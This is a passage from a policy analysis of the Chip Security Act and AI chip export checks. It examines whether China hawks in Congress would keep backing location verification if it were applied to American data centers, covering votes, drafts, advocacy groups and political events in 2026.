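Export enforcement could test the engineering, but it might make trust harder to build. Chinese regulators, who were already suspicious of Nvidia's chips in 2025, would probably distrust a treaty system based on one the United States built to keep chips out of China. Engineers could reuse what they learned, but they would have to let both sides examine the new equipment and share control of it.

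The United States has accepted international inspections of its own industry before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and some of these countries complained that their civilian industries would face a burden that American companies would not. The United States responded by offering to open its civilian nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement to do so took effect in 1980.

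The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, went further and required inspections of private American chemical plants. BIS does much of this work, collecting reports from chemical companies and escorting the international inspectors, so it already has experience with foreign officials inspecting American businesses. It could do this only after Congress passed a law in 1998 that required the reports and set out how inspectors could get a warrant if an owner refused to let them in. An AI agreement would probably need a similar law before inspectors could enter a private American data center.

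## Whether China hawks' support depends on keeping the checks abroad

AI safety advocates who tried to use export checks inside the United States might lose the allies who helped build them. This argument assumes that China hawks support the checks because the checks target China, and that hawks oppose domestic compute oversight. It also assumes that hawks believe the checks could be used domestically, and that they would withdraw their support if this happened. There is good evidence that hawks support the checks because of China. The other assumptions are mostly inference, because hawks have said very little in public about checking chips in the United States.

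### Why hawks support the checks

When Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, he said it was meant to keep American chips from "falling into the hands of adversaries like Communist China," according to his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*. He also said better security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology.

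Other supporters have given similar reasons. Representative Bill Huizenga tied the House bill to the Trump administration's plan to keep chips out of countries of concern. Representative John Moolenaar, who backed the House's package of export control bills, chairs a committee focused solely on the Chinese Communist Party. Senator Jim Banks sponsors a separate bill to block sales of Blackwell chips to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on his website, calls progress on the chip bills "a big win for China hawks" and describes the Chip Security Act as requiring companies to track their chips abroad.

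The Heritage Foundation article supporting the bill complains that Americans can track a pizza to their door but don't know where exported AI chips go. It presents this as a danger in an arms race with China and doesn't discuss chips in American data centers.

Many Democrats support the checks for the same reason. Banks worked with Elizabeth Warren to get the chip bills into the annual defense bill (NDAA). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Senate Democrats demanded votes on export controls, and their leader Chuck Schumer accused President Trump of handing China the technology to win the AI race (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The House bill had 33 sponsors by February 2026 (GeoComply and the American Security Fund, *The Chip Security Act*, 2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 the next month.

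The claim that China hawks reject domestic AI rules is too broad if "China hawk" includes Warren and Schumer. The coalition argument is mainly about Republicans.

### Whether they oppose rules at home

A China hawk could reasonably want to restrict China's computing power and leave American companies alone, since both would help the United States stay ahead. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued for leaving AI companies alone. He said they "can self-police" and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But Johnson was speaking as a party leader, and not every sponsor of the chip bills agrees with him.

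Some people might cite a Senate vote in July 2025 as evidence that hawks accept domestic regulation. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulations into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn to remove it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Only Thom Tillis voted no (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*), so Cotton, Banks and Josh Hawley all voted to remove the moratorium.

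This vote is weak evidence about hawks because almost everyone voted the same way. Even Ted Cruz, who had negotiated with Blackburn to save a shorter version of the moratorium, voted to strike it once their deal collapsed. The vote was also about whether states could regulate AI. A senator could want to protect state child safety laws, as Blackburn did with Tennessee's, and still oppose federal inspections of data centers.

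The House's record points the other way but isn't much more informative. Huizenga and Moolenaar voted for the House version of the budget bill in May 2025, when it still contained the moratorium. So did nearly every other Republican, and the bill also covered taxes, Medicaid and border security. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who also voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

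| Lawmaker | Position on China and chips | Record on AI rules at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Tom Cotton (R) | Sponsors the Chip Security Act | Voted to strike the moratorium |
| Sen. Jim Banks (R) | Sponsors a ban on Blackwell sales to China | Voted to strike the moratorium |
| Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | Proposed cutting off AI trade with China in 2025 | Voted to strike the moratorium and sponsors a federal AI testing program |
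| Rep. Bill Huizenga (R) | Sponsors the House version of the Chip Security Act | Voted for the budget bill containing the moratorium |
| Rep. John Moolenaar (R) | Backed the House export control package | Voted for the budget bill containing the moratorium |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren (D) | Pushed to put the chip bills in the defense bill | Voted to strike the moratorium |

Hawley is the clearest counterexample. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. In September 2026 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI testing bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Their bill calls for proposals to monitor AI hardware, so at least one China hawk is willing to consider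 something close to domestic compute oversight.

Other Republicans, whether or not they are hawks, also support domestic rules. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is cosponsoring a bill with Ted Lieu, a Democrat, to require a "kill switch" in powerful AI models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act took care not to require kill switches in exported chips, so Moran's support for requiring them in American models is the opposite of what the coalition argument implies.

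Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican backing the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. She said the companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to Sara Jacobs's office. She also liked that the bill lets states set their own safeguards.

Only one Republican has signed on, which makes Republican opposition look stronger than it is. Maloy and her colleagues released the outline on November 19, 2026, and were still asking for comments on a bill they had not yet introduced. Other Republicans may have had no chance to sign on, or no reason to hurry.

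None of this shows what Cotton, Banks, Huizenga or Moolenaar thinks about a domestic chip registry. Most Republican hawks would probably oppose limits on how much computing American companies can use, because such limits could slow the companies they want to win. It is much less clear that they would oppose safety testing or a confidential inventory of chips.

### Whether they expect the checks to come home

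No leading sponsor appears to have said publicly that the government might use the checks on American data centers. The best evidence that someone considered it is a clause in Huizenga's June 2026 text, under which the bill doesn't direct the Commerce Department to impose its requirements on chips in the United States. There are at least three ordinary explanations for this clause, and a less ordinary one is that the hawks' support depended on it.

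Huizenga may have wanted to avoid a dispute between committees. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, but the Energy and Commerce Committee handles much of the regulation of domestic business. A bill that seemed to regulate data centers in Virginia might have gone to both, giving a second chairman the chance to delay it. The clause would have reassured that chairman. But Huizenga also wrote the August 2025 draft for a defense bill, and that draft had no such clause. This counts slightly against the explanation, although the draft was plainly unfinished.

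The 2025 Senate bill focused on chips going abroad from the start because export law is conventionally written that way. PolicyRisk describes the bill as covering chips destined for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer," which are the standard terms in export law. Drafters would have used them whatever China hawks thought about domestic rules.

These habits don't explain the separate clause about domestic chips. Later drafts let Commerce demand information from many more companies, including American ones that need no export license. The drafters might have added the clause to make clear that this didn't turn the bill into a domestic regulation.

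Industry pressure is the explanation that best fits the rest of the June text. Huizenga also weakened the bill's main duties in that version, and the neighboring clauses on kill switches and hardware changes address companies' worries. Companies with large American data centers would have had an obvious interest in adding a clause about domestic chips.

The evidence for industry pressure is still circumstantial. Rehman thinks industry pressure also lengthened the bill's deadlines, but presents this as an assumption. Technology trade groups sent a letter to congressional leaders in September 2026, but it can't have led to the clause because they wrote it more than two months after the June text. A letter from the spring in which industry asked for the clause, or a record of the committee's negotiations, would be much better evidence.

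Industry pressure is probably the most likely explanation, perhaps combined with ordinary caution about committees and drafting. None of these explanations requires hawks to have worried about domestic use, so the clause adds little support to the coalition argument, although hawks could cite it later if Commerce tried to extend the checks.

### Who objects to surveillance

Few libertarians are complaining that the checks will be extended to chips in the United States, which suggests that people don't widely expect this. Reason, a libertarian magazine, came closest in August 2025, when it discussed the tracking devices that US authorities had reportedly hidden in chip shipments. It argued that officials would need a warrant or the company's consent, citing *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by tracking a suspect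 with a GPS device without a valid warrant.

*Jones* is a good precedent for limiting hidden trackers, such as the device officers physically attached to a car in that case. The Chip Security Act raises a different legal question because a company would know about the check and accept it as a condition of exporting chips. *Reason* mentioned the bill only in passing and didn't argue that Commerce would extend it to American data centers.

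Other critics have different worries:

- The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could make American chips less secure.
- The trade groups' September letter objects to "the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology." It says the bill would reinforce a perception that people can't trust American products, which it treats as a diplomatic problem.
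- Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, writing on the conservative site Townhall, wants to keep chip measures out of the defense bill to protect the AI chip industry.
- CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), from China's state broadcaster, warns of a threat to global supply chains.

Even the critics who raise concerns about government control are mostly thinking about foreign customers. This suggests that domestic use is not yet prominent enough in Washington to hold a coalition together or break it up. It doesn't rule out domestic use, since civil liberties groups may not have noticed an export bill.

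GeoComply, which sells location technology, and the American Security Fund both support the bill. Their paper draws a comparison with financial sanctions that should perhaps worry libertarians more than it seems to. It notes that the Treasury Department expects online financial companies to know where their users are, so that people in heavily sanctioned countries can't use their services, and recommends location data for this purpose. A company can't identify users in Iran without also checking the location of users in Ohio, so a rule aimed at people abroad can lead to routine location checks on Americans.

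Chip checks are less likely to spread in this way because exporters usually know which chips they are sending abroad. They can check the 20,000 chips in Malaysia without checking the 200,000 in Ohio.

### How safety groups present the bill

A China hawk could easily have written *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for rules to reduce severe risks from AI. The page discusses the Chinese military, the persecution of Uyghurs and American leadership in AI, and one heading is "Every chip sold to adversaries means one less chip for American firms." It does not present the checks as a step toward overseeing American firms.

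CAIS Action Fund, as the group is also known, addresses surveillance in its longer defense of the bill. It says that companies would hold the location data and report only problems, with no live feed to the government, and that the act verifies "where chips are, not what they compute." It also points out that Nvidia's customers already collect more revealing information, such as power readings that could expose AI training schedules. Advocates of domestic oversight would like to use that kind of information.

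Some of these assurances are too strong. The group says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause on them is weaker than a prohibition. If Commerce chose to create a registry, which the act allows, the data wouldn't necessarily stay with companies until something went wrong. The claim about computation fits the later drafts but not the bill as introduced, which included a study of workload verification.

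Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another group that supports AI safety rules, used similar language about a related bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers. After the Senate passed it unanimously, ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, said the country had to stop smugglers if it wanted "to continue to lead on AI," according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

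Neither group says in these materials that it wants to use chip checks domestically later. Researchers, including Avellar and Grunewald and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have discussed wider uses more openly, but most of their suggestions concern international agreements or don't specify where the checks would be used.

Both safety groups openly support domestic rules in separate campaigns, so it would be unfair to conclude that they have a secret plan. They may think that smuggling is a serious problem, and an advocate who fears a dangerous AI race might want to slow China's laboratories for that reason alone.

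Still, their choice of arguments could cause trouble later. A senator who supported the checks after hearing that they reveal only location would have a legitimate complaint if the same groups then proposed domestic workload verification as the natural next step. The groups would be in a better position proposing it as a separate law and defending it on its merits.

### What could make hawks withdraw

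No leading China hawk appears to have threatened to stop supporting the checks if the government used them at home. Any prediction therefore has to rest on hawks' stated aims, which suggest that their reaction would depend on the purpose of the domestic checks.

If Commerce extended the checks to a data center in Ohio, it might ask the owner to confirm that nobody had secretly shipped its chips to China. Hawks would have good reason to support this, since a chip smuggled from Ohio helps China as much as one smuggled from Malaysia. Commerce might instead ask which Chinese companies were renting the chips. Cotton would probably welcome that too, because he says he has warned about China obtaining chips "through both smuggling and remote access," according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

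Commerce might also use the checks to enforce a limit on how large a model an American company could train, and many Republican hawks would probably object. The chips are in the same place in all three cases, so hawks may care less about whether a check is foreign or domestic than about whether it restrains China or an American company.

Hawks would also do better to keep the foreign checks and prohibit the domestic use than to give up the checks. Congress has long done something like this with guns. Dealers must keep records of their sales, which federal agents can use to trace a gun found at a crime scene. But since the late 1970s, lawmakers have used spending bills to stop the government from gathering those records into a central database. The records and the tracing system survived because opponents of a registry could block it directly.

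Hawks could similarly forbid the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to spend money on domestic checks, or replace the clause on domestic chips with a real prohibition. Either change would hurt safety advocates who wanted domestic oversight but leave the export checks in place.

Timing also affects how much the coalition could lose. Before the defense bill passes, a few angry senators could get the Chip Security Act removed from it. Once the act is law, they would have to pass a repeal, which would mean voting to make smuggling easier. Safety advocates would be more vulnerable if they needed a new law to apply the checks at home, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

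The coalition argument is therefore strongest as advice for the next few weeks, when an advocate could endanger the act by announcing that it was a first step toward limiting American training runs. The argument is much less convincing as a prediction that hawks would later dismantle a working system.

### What changed in late 2026

In early September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Republican leaders' reactions that week gave ample evidence for the view that the party rejected domestic rules. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing before its election recess.

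But even then the party was divided. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state laws, disagreed with Trump that the issue was a hoax, though he wanted industry to take the lead. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon spoke at the same "Pro-Human AI" event as Bernie Sanders. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

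On September 29, about two weeks after his "hoax" post, Trump signed an accord in which AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the licensing system in Schiff's MONITOR Act would "in effect" make the administration's current approach official. Hawley had already said the administration was doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it."

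These events weaken the claim that Republicans reject every kind of domestic oversight. The administration opposed new laws but now expects companies to accept auditors. Republicans who object to legislation may be less bothered by an arrangement the president controls. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor can review a company's safety practices without a registry of its chips.

The Nvidia scandal has had a different effect. In November, reports revealed that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, had had an affair with a woman connected to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Huang told Congress that he had not known she might be a Chinese asset. Republicans and Democrats both attacked him at hearings in early December, and Talking Points Memo reported that a bill to tighten export controls might attract a veto-proof majority.

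The Megaspeed controversy helps the Chip Security Act, but mostly by strengthening the motive hawks already had. The senators are angry because American chips may have gone to China. Cotton called the controversy "just the tip of the iceberg," referring to smuggling and remote access. Politico, quoted by Political Wire, described the chip bills Tim Scott endorsed on December 3 as restrictions on sales to China. The scandal might make some members less willing to let AI companies police themselves at home, but there is little direct evidence of that yet.

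The midterm elections could matter more, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and will be able to schedule hearings and votes on domestic AI rules without the approval of Republican hawks. Republican Senator Kevin Cramer already refers to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" when he talks about the Banking Committee's plans for Nvidia.

They will still need Republican votes if Trump objects. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an appetite for heavy regulation in the new Congress but expects a veto threat to keep any law modest. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The chip bills might reach those numbers, but the SAFE AI Act, with one Republican backer, is far short of them.

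A better test will come when Maloy and her Democratic colleagues formally introduce their bill, which could limit the computing power American companies use to build new models. Republicans who voted to check chips in Malaysia will then have to decide whether to cosponsor it.
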